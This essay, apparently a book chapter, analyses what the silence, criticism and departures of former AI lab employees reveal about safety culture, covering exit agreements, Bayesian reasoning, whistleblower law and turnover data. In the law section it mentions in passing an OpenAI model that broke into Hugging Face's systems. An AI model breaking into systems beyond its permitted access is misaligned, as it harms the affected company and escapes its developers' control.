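In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign secret nondisparagement agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had put standard nondisparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had decided that these terms conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. He also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people raising safety concerns.

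McCandlish also said that some of the old agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. A researcher who had left Anthropic in 2022 replied that his had clearly forbidden him to mention it, and that McCandlish might not have known. Anthropic then confirmed that everyone could now talk about having signed, and it released this researcher from his whole agreement. The researcher himself thought the company had not behaved that badly.

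The penalties were very different. Severance is extra money, often a few weeks' or months' pay, and a departing employee who wants to stay free to criticise can turn it down. People leaving OpenAI stood to lose their vested equity, so Anthropic's version would have deterred fewer people. But because Anthropic's version was secret, outsiders misread the silence of those it did deter in the same way.

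Companies don't usually publish their exit agreements, so the best guides to the terms in 2026 are the promises companies made in 2024 and how recent former employees behave. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, Anthropic promised that any nondisparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose the clause. The behaviour of recent former employees fits these promises. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, record Coxon's statement on X that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Under OpenAI's old terms, he would have risked losing his equity and facing an unlimited claim for damages.

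Confidentiality agreements are still in place, though, and they affect what departing employees say. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not say specifically why he was leaving. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no examples. A confidentiality agreement could explain the lack of detail, but he may also have had nothing specific to report.

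Not every lab has given up these clauses. In March 2025 Meta persuaded an arbitrator to order Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, to stop promoting her memoir about the company. The order relied on a nondisparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement. Although she had not worked in AI research, people at Meta's AI lab will have noticed the order.

### What ten silent leavers are worth

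When criticism carries no penalty, silence from several leavers can be strong evidence that a lab's safety culture is good. Suppose that, with nothing to stop them, 40% of leavers would publicly criticise a lab with a poor culture and 5% would criticise a lab with a good one. A single leaver then has a 60% chance of staying silent if the culture is poor and a 95% chance if it is good, a likelihood ratio of 0.63. For ten silent leavers, the ratio is 0.63 to the power of ten, or about 0.01. An outsider who initially saw a 30% chance that the culture was poor would lower that estimate to below 1%.

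If a penalty deters nine critics in ten, only 4% of leavers speak out when the culture is poor, and 0.5% when it is good. The ratio for one silent leaver is then 0.96 / 0.995, or about 0.965, and for ten it is about 0.7. The same outsider's probability that the culture is poor falls from 30% to 23%, so she has learned very little from the silence.

Criticism keeps its full weight. It was eight times as probable at a poor lab before the penalty (40% against 5%) and it is eight times as probable afterwards (4% against 0.5%). This makes an enormous difference when one leaver in ten speaks out:

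| What the outsider sees | Chance of a poor culture if leavers are free to speak | Chance of a poor culture if the penalty deters nine critics in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten leavers, all silent | Falls from 30% to under 1% | Falls from 30% to 23% |
| Ten leavers, one of them a critic | Falls from 30% to 5% | Rises from 30% to 71% |

When a company penalises criticism, the silence of nine colleagues hardly counts against one critic's account, though it would easily outweigh that account if everyone were free to speak. "Only one person has complained" is therefore a good defence only for a company whose former staff can say what they like.

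Outsiders also need to know that the penalty exists. Until May 2024 hardly anyone outside OpenAI did, so sensible people could have applied a factor close to 0.01 when the true figure was nearer 0.7. The secrecy clause damaged public understanding more than the ban on criticism did, because people can allow for a ban they know about.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the leavers decide independently, but often they don't. Ten people from one team may take advice from the same lawyer or agree among themselves to keep quiet. If the other nine follow the first, the silence of all ten is only as much evidence as one person's, and even without a penalty the estimate falls only from 30% to 21%.

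The calculation also assumes that the penalty deters the same share of critics at good and bad labs, which may not be true. People with minor grievances have less reason to risk their savings, so a penalty could filter out petty complaints and let the serious ones through. If it deterred 80% of critics at poor labs and 95% at good ones, 8% and 0.25% would speak, and one criticism would have a ratio of 32. But employees may be most afraid to speak at the worst labs. If the penalty deterred 95% of critics at poor labs and only half at good ones, 2% and 2.5% would speak, and a criticism would be slightly reassuring. The meaning of a criticism therefore depends heavily on which critics the penalty deters, though the reassuring effect can't be strong in practice, since companies don't welcome resignation threads.

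### When silence counts against the silent

In a well-known economic argument, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that if people can prove good news without losing anything by it, the public should assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

Suppose each lab could publish an audited safety score, on the earlier scale from 0 to 100, for free. If the public assumes that silent labs are average, at 50, every lab above 50 will publish. The silent labs then average 25, so every lab above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the worst lab has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling.

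Outsiders can draw conclusions from silence only if the silent party could prove the news and publish it without penalty, and the public knows this. These conditions do not hold for a former employee bound by a gag clause. Her contract gives her a reason to avoid discussing the lab whether she thinks well or badly of it.

Ronald Dye worked out in 1985 what happens when some parties can't disclose and the public can't tell which. If the share of labs unable to publish is *q*, and their inability has nothing to do with their scores, the public's estimate for a silent lab settles at

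100 × √*q* / (1 + √*q*)

A few people with a good excuse for silence are enough to protect many who have none. With *q* at 10%, a silent lab gets an estimate of 24, which is still bad. The estimate rises to 33 at 25% and to 49 at 90%, which is almost the same as if nobody had expected the lab to publish anything.

A company is much freer to answer than its former staff are. It can publish how long it spent testing a model or how much computing power a safety team received. It has some legitimate reasons for keeping quiet, such as trade secrets, security, employees' privacy and legal advice ahead of an expected lawsuit, so its silence on a broad question should count only moderately against it. Those reasons are weaker when the question is narrow. Piper asked OpenAI how the equity clauses had got into papers Altman signed without his knowing the clauses were there, and the company did not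 answer directly. An innocent explanation would have helped the company a great deal and revealed no technical secrets. Its silence should count somewhat against Altman's account, although a cautious lawyer might have advised it whatever the truth was.

A lab can also release its former staff from contracts that stop them from criticising it. It loses little by doing so if it expects them to speak well of it, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious of a lab that keeps enforcing those contracts after they become public.

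### Why most released leavers still said nothing

If the contracts kept people quiet, there should have been a burst of criticism once OpenAI lifted them, and there was a small one. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. The twelve leavers filed their court brief the following spring. But over 500 people may have signed the exit agreements, and Piper said that the overwhelming majority of those who received the release email made no immediate public comment.

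The simplest explanation for former employees' silence is that most of them had no serious complaint. Hilton thought most people aren't inclined to disparage a former employer anyway, and that few wanted to be associated with a public controversy. He also mentioned the remaining legal uncertainty and the other ways the company could retaliate.

In the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave different reasons for staying silent. The main one was confidentiality. Another was the labs' informal power over critics, since they could be less willing to collaborate on research or could make life harder for a critic's friends. A third was that some researchers wanted outsiders to see them as neutral experts rather than campaigners. The former employee had signed the exit agreement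 but could not recall the financial penalty ever influencing them, and had assumed that reasonable criticism wasn't covered.

That is evidence against the idea that the contract deterred nine in ten critics. It comes from one unusually relevant witness, who had sold all their OpenAI equity by then. Piper also reported that most people who objected to the terms gave in when OpenAI pressed them, so the money mattered to many others. They might have signed to keep their equity even if they had nothing they wanted to say.

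The post became an accidental test of how much silence means, because it proposed that former employees announce publicly if they were free of the agreement. The idea came from warrant canaries, which are notices stating that an internet company has received no secret government demands for data. The company removes the notice if it receives such a demand. If every former employee who was free said so, silence would identify those who were still bound, which is another example of unravelling.

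When the post went up, only five people had publicly said that OpenAI had released them. The post suggested that many others were still gagged, but Piper thought this was wrong. She had been in touch with about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her they had been released. She was in touch with many more afterwards. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she had not heard from anyone who had signed since 2019 and had not been released. So it seems that hundreds of people were free and didn't bother to say so, even though saying so would have criticised nobody.

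If people stay silent about something that harmless, their silence about a lab's safety culture must be weak evidence too. The 40% in the calculation was probably far too high. When caution, loyalty and confidentiality keep nine in ten potential critics quiet, the right factor for ten silent leavers is still 0.7, with or without a nondisparagement clause.

For a group as large as 500, counting the people who do speak is more useful. If 4% of leavers from a poor lab and 0.5% from a good one complain in public, the poor lab would produce about 20 critics and the good one two or three. OpenAI has had well over a dozen, which fits a poor lab better at those rates, but a good lab would produce 15 if 3% of its leavers complained. Nobody knows the true rates, and people who sign the same letter have not decided independently.

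The evidence is better on whether such contracts suppress criticism in general. California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped employers from using nondisclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by the economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, compares Glassdoor reviews of employers from before and after the laws. Workers in industries where these agreements are common gave their employers lower ratings after the laws, and hid less about themselves when they posted, relative to workers in industries where the agreements are rare.

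This design is much stronger than asking people why they kept quiet, because the rules changed for reasons unrelated to any one employer. The results also suggest that contracts deter people who post anonymously. We can't use them to estimate how many AI researchers stay silent, because the laws covered only unlawful conduct and Glassdoor reviewers mostly have ordinary jobs, so the "nine in ten" remains a guess.

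Current and former employees who are silent in public may have complained loudly inside the lab. Lau and colleagues relay a *New York Times* report from September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing so that releases would stay on schedule. Anyone relying only on public statements would have missed those warnings until the newspaper reported them.

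### What the law protects

A law that protected critics would make silence more informative, since fewer people would have a good reason to stay silent. Current laws don't protect much criticism of a lab's safety culture, mainly because they are designed for people reporting a specific wrong to an authority.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law written for staff at the biggest AI developers. It protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not use contracts or retaliation to stop these employees from reporting to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, meaning one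 that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Coxon worked on pretraining, so the law probably wouldn't have covered him. It also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the newspapers.

Federal securities rules protect a wider group of people. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to it, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had broken the rule. But the rule covers safety complaints only when they are also complaints about misleading investors. An employee could rely on it to report that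 a share prospectus contained lies about safety tests, but not to report that honestly reported tests were far too short.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects former workers and contractors as well as current staff, and people can't sign these rights away. It also protects some public statements, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. This is the only one of these laws that could protect something like a resignation thread. However, the writer must be reporting a breach, and someone employed in San Francisco would find the directive difficult to use.

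The proposed federal law would fill part of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The proposal would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Congress was still working on the defence bill at the start of December 2026, so employees could not yet rely on these protections.

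| Law | Main complaints it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Dangers below the catastrophic threshold, reports from most other staff, and anything said to the press or public |
| SEC rule | Weak or rushed safety work about which the company has not misled investors |
| EU directive and AI Act | Bad habits that break no rule, and most complaints from staff employed outside the EU |
| Proposed federal act | General complaints about priorities that identify no specific danger, and public statements |

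In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch apply the current whistleblower rules to the case of the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems. They imagine an employee who saw the danger in advance and told the government, and conclude that it is unclear whether any law would have protected her. A break-in at one company would probably not have met California's threshold. Under the federal proposal she would have a good case, because she could point to a specific model and a specific weakness.

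Leike's complaint that safety had taken second place to products, and Robinson's view that OpenAI finds its problems too late, would be much harder to fit under any of these laws. Both are judgments about a pattern, which may not include a single reportable event. The people best placed to describe a lab's safety culture therefore rely mostly on the company's promise not to punish them.

Even an employee whose complaint is covered may struggle to prove that the company punished her for it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues can't easily find out which account is true, but they still have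 to decide whether to raise concerns of their own.

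## Who leaves, who stays, and whom do outsiders hear?

Before outsiders hear an insider's account of an AI lab, the lab has hired that person, who has then stayed, resigned or lost the job, decided to speak publicly, and attracted enough attention to be heard. Each step favours some kinds of people over others, so the insiders who are heard can be very unlike the lab's workforce as a whole.

### From the workforce to the headlines

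Some of the sorting happens during hiring, before anyone has a complaint. Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until about August 2026, wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company selects for altruistic employees and leaders. Vendrov (2026) recalls in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* that when the company was hiring him, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge to donate two-thirds of his equity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had. People who find that question absurd probably choose to work elsewhere.

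A lab that recruits people who worry about AI will see more worried people leave than other labs do, even if it behaves better. A far more reckless lab might never produce a critic if it hired no such people. In February 2026, two co-founders left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, within two days, by which point half its founders had gone. Tech Brew described their farewell posts as amicable. The posts are hardly evidence of a good safety culture at xAI, because the people most likely to object may never have applied.

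Companies also choose whom to dismiss. By mid-May 2024, seven OpenAI safety researchers were known to have left within six months. OpenAI had dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for leaking information. Dismissal gives critics a grievance and lets the company argue for ignoring them, whether or not they were right.

Contracts and caution keep most people who leave quiet, but some later change their minds, so an outsider's record of who has stayed silent can go out of date. William Saunders, who had worked on Leike's team, resigned in February 2024 and declined to say why. In August he and Kokotajlo wrote to a California state senator that OpenAI's objections to a proposed safety law did "not seem in good faith".

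Reporters filter these accounts too. Tech Brew's article grouped the xAI departures with those of Sharma from Anthropic and Hitzig from OpenAI, as examples of people responsible for AI safety leaving over ethical concerns. Of those four, only Sharma had worked as a safety researcher. Hitzig objected to advertising, and the xAI founders had simply said goodbye. Tech Brew said that the exact reasons varied, but a reader skimming the piece would probably remember four safety resignations. Such lists also often include Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, though he wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AI. He may have been polite or bound by contract, but what he wrote was favourable.

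### Why the most worried may leave first

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). He pointed out that the people who care most about quality often leave first, and that they would also have complained most effectively. When a public school gets worse, for example, the parents who care most about education may be the first to move their children to private schools, so the school loses the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it.

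Exit is unusually easy for AI researchers because rival labs compete to hire them. Hirschman noticed that an organisation's managers may even be glad when their most demanding critics can go elsewhere. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and some researchers who might still be arguing with OpenAI's managers now work at Anthropic.

Loyalty delays departures. Hirschman used the word for an attachment that keeps people in a declining organisation, usually because they hope that they or somebody else can turn it around. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for quite some time before he reached breaking point. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that Kokotajlo had started to consider leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, and regretted waiting until the following April. A resignation date is therefore a poor guide to when the trouble began.

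Worried staff at AI labs have another reason to stay. A parent can get her child out of a bad school, but someone who thinks her employer might build a system that kills everyone can't escape the danger by resigning. If she believes her presence makes the lab slightly more careful, she has more reason to stay as the lab gets worse.

Hirschman saw this reasoning among American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government, and he distrusted it. Their colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose views were predictable and therefore easy to discount. President Johnson reportedly greeted one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Similarly, the presence of worried people at a lab is weak evidence that its managers listen to them. A decision that one of them changed would be more useful evidence.

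The most worried employees might be the first to leave or the last, and Hirschman's theory doesn't settle which will happen at a particular company. Keith Dowding and colleagues reviewed three decades of research on the theory in 2000 and were disappointed with the empirical support for it. The example below assumes that worried people leave faster, which seems likely when rivals are hiring.

### Six critics or 48

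Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, and 5% are alarmed about its safety culture. Each year, 30% of the alarmed staff and 10% of everyone else leave. Of the alarmed leavers, 40% criticise the lab in public, while 2% of the other leavers say something favourable.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and 50 of them are alarmed about safety. In a year, 15 of those 50 leave, and six of the 15 speak publicly. Of the other 950, 95 leave and about two of them speak publicly. Around six of the eight public statements are critical, although 95% of the staff were not alarmed. If 40% of the staff were alarmed instead, the same rates would produce about 49 public statements, 48 of them critical.

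| In one year | 5% of staff alarmed | 40% of staff alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed leavers | 15 | 120 |
| Other leavers | 95 | 60 |
| Critical statements | 6 | 48 |
| Favourable statements | About 2 | About 1 |
| Share of statements that are critical | 76% | 98% |
| Share of all staff who leave | 11% | 18% |

An outsider who notices only that nearly everyone who speaks is critical will struggle to tell these labs apart. News coverage makes it harder. If reporters cover half of the critical statements and a tenth of the favourable ones, the critical shares become 94% and over 99%. But the second lab still has eight times as many critics, so it is better to count critics and compare the number with the size of the workforce:

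share of staff alarmed = critics ÷ (headcount × share of alarmed staff who leave × share of those who speak)

For the first lab this is 6 ÷ (1,000 × 0.3 × 0.4), or 5%. The estimate depends on the two rates, which nobody outside the lab knows. If 10% of alarmed leavers speak rather than 40%, six critics would mean that 20% of the staff are alarmed.

The rate of leaving matters just as much. Zarkesh wrote that not many people leave Anthropic. Suppose that 40% of a lab's staff are alarmed but only 5% of them leave each year, because the pay is excellent or they hope to influence the company. The lab then produces eight critics a year, hardly more than the lab where 5% were alarmed. A low number of critics is reassuring only if worried staff have been leaving at a normal rate.

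Team size matters too. Six critics from a lab of 1,000 are a tiny fraction of the workforce. If all six worked on a 30-person team that tests models for dangerous abilities, they are a fifth of the people best placed to know how the testing went. But they might all have quarrelled with the same manager, which would be less likely if they came from six teams.

These departures also change what the remaining staff report. After a year, the first lab has 35 alarmed employees among 890, or 3.9%. If people keep leaving at the same rates and the lab hires nobody, the figure falls to 2.4% by the end of the third year. Managers could then truthfully announce that the share of worried staff had halved since the start, even though neither the lab nor anyone's opinion of it had changed.

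### What leaving and staying do to judgment

People who leave may have a grievance, and their knowledge goes out of date. Vendrov is unusually frank about his limits. He held a junior role, describes events between October 2022 and May 2023, and wrote from memory in October 2026. He says he has very little idea what is happening at Anthropic now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the company's median employee has been there for about nine months. If he is roughly right, most current staff joined after the events Vendrov describes.

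Vendrov also explains that he favoured emotionally intense moments because he remembered them more clearly and could share them without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Other former employees face the same restriction, so outsiders should expect even well-informed ones to describe the lab's atmosphere at length but give few numbers.

Money can affect the judgment of both leavers and stayers. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, gives that figure as the monthly cost per person. This is the company's average cost, not a typical salary, but even a fraction of it would be a lot to give up. Someone who gave up that much by leaving won't want to find that she was wrong about the company. Her colleagues who stayed have an even stronger motive to decide that the company is fine, because they want to keep earning the money.

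Incentives and majority opinion can shape stayers' views without making them cynical. In 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a lab depends on both. He wasn't surprised that each company had concluded that humanity would benefit if that company won the race. Stayers can also see only part of what happens at a company, especially one as siloed and secretive as Vendrov says Anthropic now is.

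Zarkesh describes this kind of motivated reasoning in himself. He joined Anthropic in October 2024 and still believes its founders were sincere. In his account, that belief causes the trouble, because staff who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise on safety becomes easier to justify. The argument depends on distrusting the competition, so staff also have an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. He began to doubt Anthropic's effect on the world while working there, but he says he didn't appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left".

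His change of mind might instead reflect the hundreds of conversations he had after leaving with people at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists. They have their own incentives, and a listener at Anthropic might say that he had swapped one group's biases for another's. He can't settle this by introspection, because we would expect him to feel that he sees more clearly in either case.

His letter is more useful where it doesn't depend on his state of mind. He gives two examples of safety policies that he thinks Anthropic dropped because of competition. Anthropic removed its commitment to unilaterally pause development of more capable models under certain conditions. It also reversed a decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't keep customers' exchanges with its models. Outsiders can look up both decisions and argue about the reasons. It is harder to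 check his most direct remark about safety culture, that he was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that might put Anthropic behind.

He also gives the company "a great deal of credit", citing its published alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend), its decision to let outside evaluators work inside the company, a delay to its next big training run, and the transfer of a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. Like Robinson's kind words about his colleagues, these concessions make the rest of the letter more credible. They are weaker evidence that the company's sacrifices were large, because he had left about three months before he wrote and may know about some of them only from Anthropic's announcements.

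Much of his criticism isn't about safety culture. He argues that Anthropic has sped up the AI race and that its hostility towards China and its competitors has made cooperation harder. A lab could do both even if it ran every test properly and delayed launches whenever the results were bad.

### What employer reviews show about who speaks

Research on employer reviews offers some evidence about which employees volunteer an opinion. Marinescu, Chamberlain and colleagues (2021), in *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews*, studied Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers from one to five stars. Some people post a review unprompted, while others post because Glassdoor stops showing them salaries and reviews until they contribute something. People in the second group have a reason to write even without strong feelings, so their ratings are probably closer to those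 of the whole workforce.

In a full draft of the paper, Marinescu and colleagues compared the two groups in 188,623 American reviews from 2013 to 2016, adjusting for differences such as age, education and industry. Voluntary reviewers were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five. Their average rating was only 0.035 stars higher, because the extra praise and complaints nearly cancelled out.

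Even so, the bias changed some rankings. Consulting ranked above advertising and marketing among the prompted reviewers but below it among the volunteers. Outsiders comparing two fairly similar AI labs could likewise rank them in the wrong order, particularly if one lab's staff are more talkative.

The bias toward favorable reviews may reflect the sample, which contained only reviews of current employers. Quite plausibly, people who stay are moved to post by enthusiasm and people who leave by disappointment. Marinescu and colleagues also suggest that some companies encourage their staff to post good reviews. An AI lab has good reason to do the same, so a burst of cheerful posts from its employees after a critical resignation partly reflects how many of them felt like joining in.

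They also ran an experiment with 639 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. When participants could choose whether to review their employer for no extra pay, 67% did so. A bonus worth three-quarters of their fee raised that to 84%. By contrast, the vast majority of people who leave AI labs say nothing in public about safety. With so few speakers, there is far more room for bias than there was in the experiment, so the small effect on Glassdoor's average shouldn't reassure anyone much.

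### Half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff

Departures are attractive as evidence because they don't require anyone to speak. The best-known figure comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman in August 2024 that nearly half of OpenAI's artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety staff had left that year. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo counted about 30 people who had worked on AGI's long-term risks, of whom about 16 remained.

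Kokotajlo chose a small denominator that excludes people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing products. If the company had employed 100 safety staff of all kinds and only these 14 had left, the share would be 14%. The narrower group is a reasonable choice, since its work had the least commercial value and was the easiest to neglect. But people who repeat the figure often lose the distinction between "half of the AGI safety researchers" and "half of the safety staff". Kokotajlo had also left four months earlier, so he presumably relied on friends who were still there.

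Some turnover is normal. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers, found that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI loses about 18% of them each year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, compared with the 14 departures Kokotajlo counted.

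If each person had decided independently, a loss that large would happen by chance about once in 200,000 tries, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the decisions weren't independent. Leike and Sutskever, who led the main team, had resigned, OpenAI had dissolved the team, and Anthropic was hiring. A team whose managers left over pay might lose people just as fast. The size of the loss shows that something happened to this group in particular, but outsiders need other evidence to know what it was.

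Kokotajlo admitted that he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons, though he suspected that they matched his own. At least one person on the list, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, had publicly given a different reason. He left for Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment research. He wrote that a lack of support for this research was not why he was leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. He might have been tactful about his old colleagues, but it would be wrong to count him as a critic because of Kokotajlo's suspicion when his own statement contradicts it.

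Some people who leave also come back. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, left in late 2024 and co-founded the AI company Thinking Machines. She left Thinking Machines in the summer of 2026, saying that being a co-founder was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) relayed a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on using AI to improve future AI systems. A list of safety staff who have quit OpenAI would include her departure but could easily omit her return.

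Reorganisations cause a similar problem. Tech Brew relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team in February 2026. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed as "chief futurist". If the rest of the team stayed too, a count of departures would miss the change, while a count of dissolved teams would record all seven people as lost.

### Which comparison would make a departure rate informative?

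Outsiders can't learn much from company-wide departure rates about how many staff are alarmed. Judging by SignalFire's figures, about 11% of staff leave Anthropic each year and 18% leave OpenAI. These happen to be the overall rates at the two imaginary labs, where 5% and 40% of staff were alarmed. But pay, management, age and the number of recruiters calling all affect whether people leave, so outsiders can't conclude from the match that 40% of OpenAI's staff were alarmed. Meta's rate works out at 20% a year, and SignalFire considers OpenAI's retention normal for a large technology company.

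Moves between rivals may be more revealing, because the people making them know the industry. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that OpenAI engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to one. These people may have preferred Anthropic's attitude to safety, but they may also have preferred its prospects, pay or share price. The ratios may also partly reflect hiring, since a fast-growing company has more jobs to offer.

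Growth distorts another popular measure, the ratio of hires to departures, even more. Fortune (2026) published the research firm Zeki's figures for researchers and advanced engineers. In 2025 the ratio was 22 at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI and three at Meta, while DeepMind's had fallen to about two by the third quarter of 2026. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 such staff and lose 100. If one hires 2,200 and the other 200, their ratios are 22 and two, though both lost 10% of their staff. Dividing departures by year-end staff has the same flaw. If a lab grows from 1,000 to 3,000 staff while 150 of the original 1,000 leave, it has lost 15% of them, but this calculation gives 5%.

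A better test compares safety researchers with other researchers at the same lab, over the same period and with similar seniority and time in the job. If 30% of the safety researchers leave in a year and 28% of the others do, the lab probably has a general problem with keeping people. If the figures are 30% and 10%, something is affecting safety researchers in particular. That could still be a rival's recruiting campaign, so the next step is to check for the same gap at other labs. If safety researchers everywhere leave at three times the rate of their colleagues, the cause is probably the job market. If this happens at only one lab, the cause is more likely to be something about that lab.

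Outsiders could do much of this without anyone's cooperation. They could list everyone who wrote a lab's safety papers in a given year and everyone who wrote its papers on making models more capable, then check where they all work two years later. Fixing both lists in advance would prevent anyone from choosing the denominators to suit an argument. The method would miss people who don't publish, and it would work badly at a lab that discourages safety papers. Kokotajlo said OpenAI had begun to discourage papers on the risks of AGI.

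Recording where people go would also help. Zeki found that of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A safety researcher who takes a similar job at another lab probably still thinks the work is worth doing inside a company, and her move may reflect a poor opinion of her old lab. If she moves to a product team for twice the money, her departure is hardly evidence about safety culture. If she leaves the industry altogether, she may have lost faith in all the labs, as Coxon did, or she may just be tired.

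## When do several accounts count for more than one?

Suppose five former employees of a lab each publish a harsh statement, and each statement is three times as probable if the lab's safety culture is poor as if it is good. If the accounts are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 3⁵ = 243, and an outsider who started out 30% confident that the culture is poor should end up at 99%. But if four of the five are only repeating what the fifth told them, the ratio for the whole group is still 3, and the outsider should end up at 56%.

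Multiplying is correct only when the accounts are conditionally independent. Two accounts, A and B, meet this condition if

P(A and B | poor culture) = P(A | poor culture) × P(B | poor culture)

and the same holds for a good culture. In other words, once we know what the culture is like, hearing one account doesn't change the chance of hearing the other. The accounts can still tend to appear together, because a poor culture makes both more probable. They just can't share any other cause.

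Even an unlikely shared cause makes a big difference to how much weight matching accounts deserve. Suppose each of five colleagues has a 60% chance of criticising the lab if its culture is poor and a 20% chance if it is good. There is also a small chance that their whole team fell out with its manager over something unrelated to safety, in which case all five criticise the lab regardless of its culture.

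| How the five accounts are connected | Combined likelihood ratio | Where an outsider who started at 30% ends |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 243 | 99% |
| 1% chance of a team-wide quarrel | About 8 | 78% |
| 5% chance of a team-wide quarrel | About 2.5 | 51% |
| Four people repeat the fifth | 3 | 56% |

Without a quarrel, all five people from the team would criticise a good lab only about once in 3,000 cases. So if all five do criticise a good lab, a quarrel is almost certainly the reason, even if quarrels are rare. If the chance of a quarrel is 5%, five critics are slightly weaker evidence against the lab than one would be, because their unanimity suggests a quarrel.

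### Why a headcount doesn't settle a dispute

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree about something she can't judge herself. She could count the experts on each side, but he thought the count could easily mislead her. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement gives her no further evidence, no matter how many followers he has.

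Goldman didn't demand complete independence. A second person's agreement adds something as long as this ratio is above one:

P(she agrees | the first person says it and it is true) ÷ P(she agrees | the first person says it and it is false)

Suppose a researcher says her team never got the computing power it was promised. If a colleague reposts this out of loyalty, his repost has a likelihood ratio of one, because he would have reposted the claim whether or not it was true. If he first looks up the team's requests and would have kept quiet if they had been granted, the ratio is well above one, even though he only looked because of her post.

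A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose three critics reached their views separately, and each account is three times as likely if the lab's safety culture is poor as if it is good. Together they multiply the odds of a poor culture by 27. If twenty colleagues praise the lab because a respected manager praised it first, they count as one defender. Goldman suggested that novices also look at experts' arguments, credentials, biases and track records. An outsider who can't tell how independent the accounts are has to rely more on these.

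### Agreement can also show who is reliable

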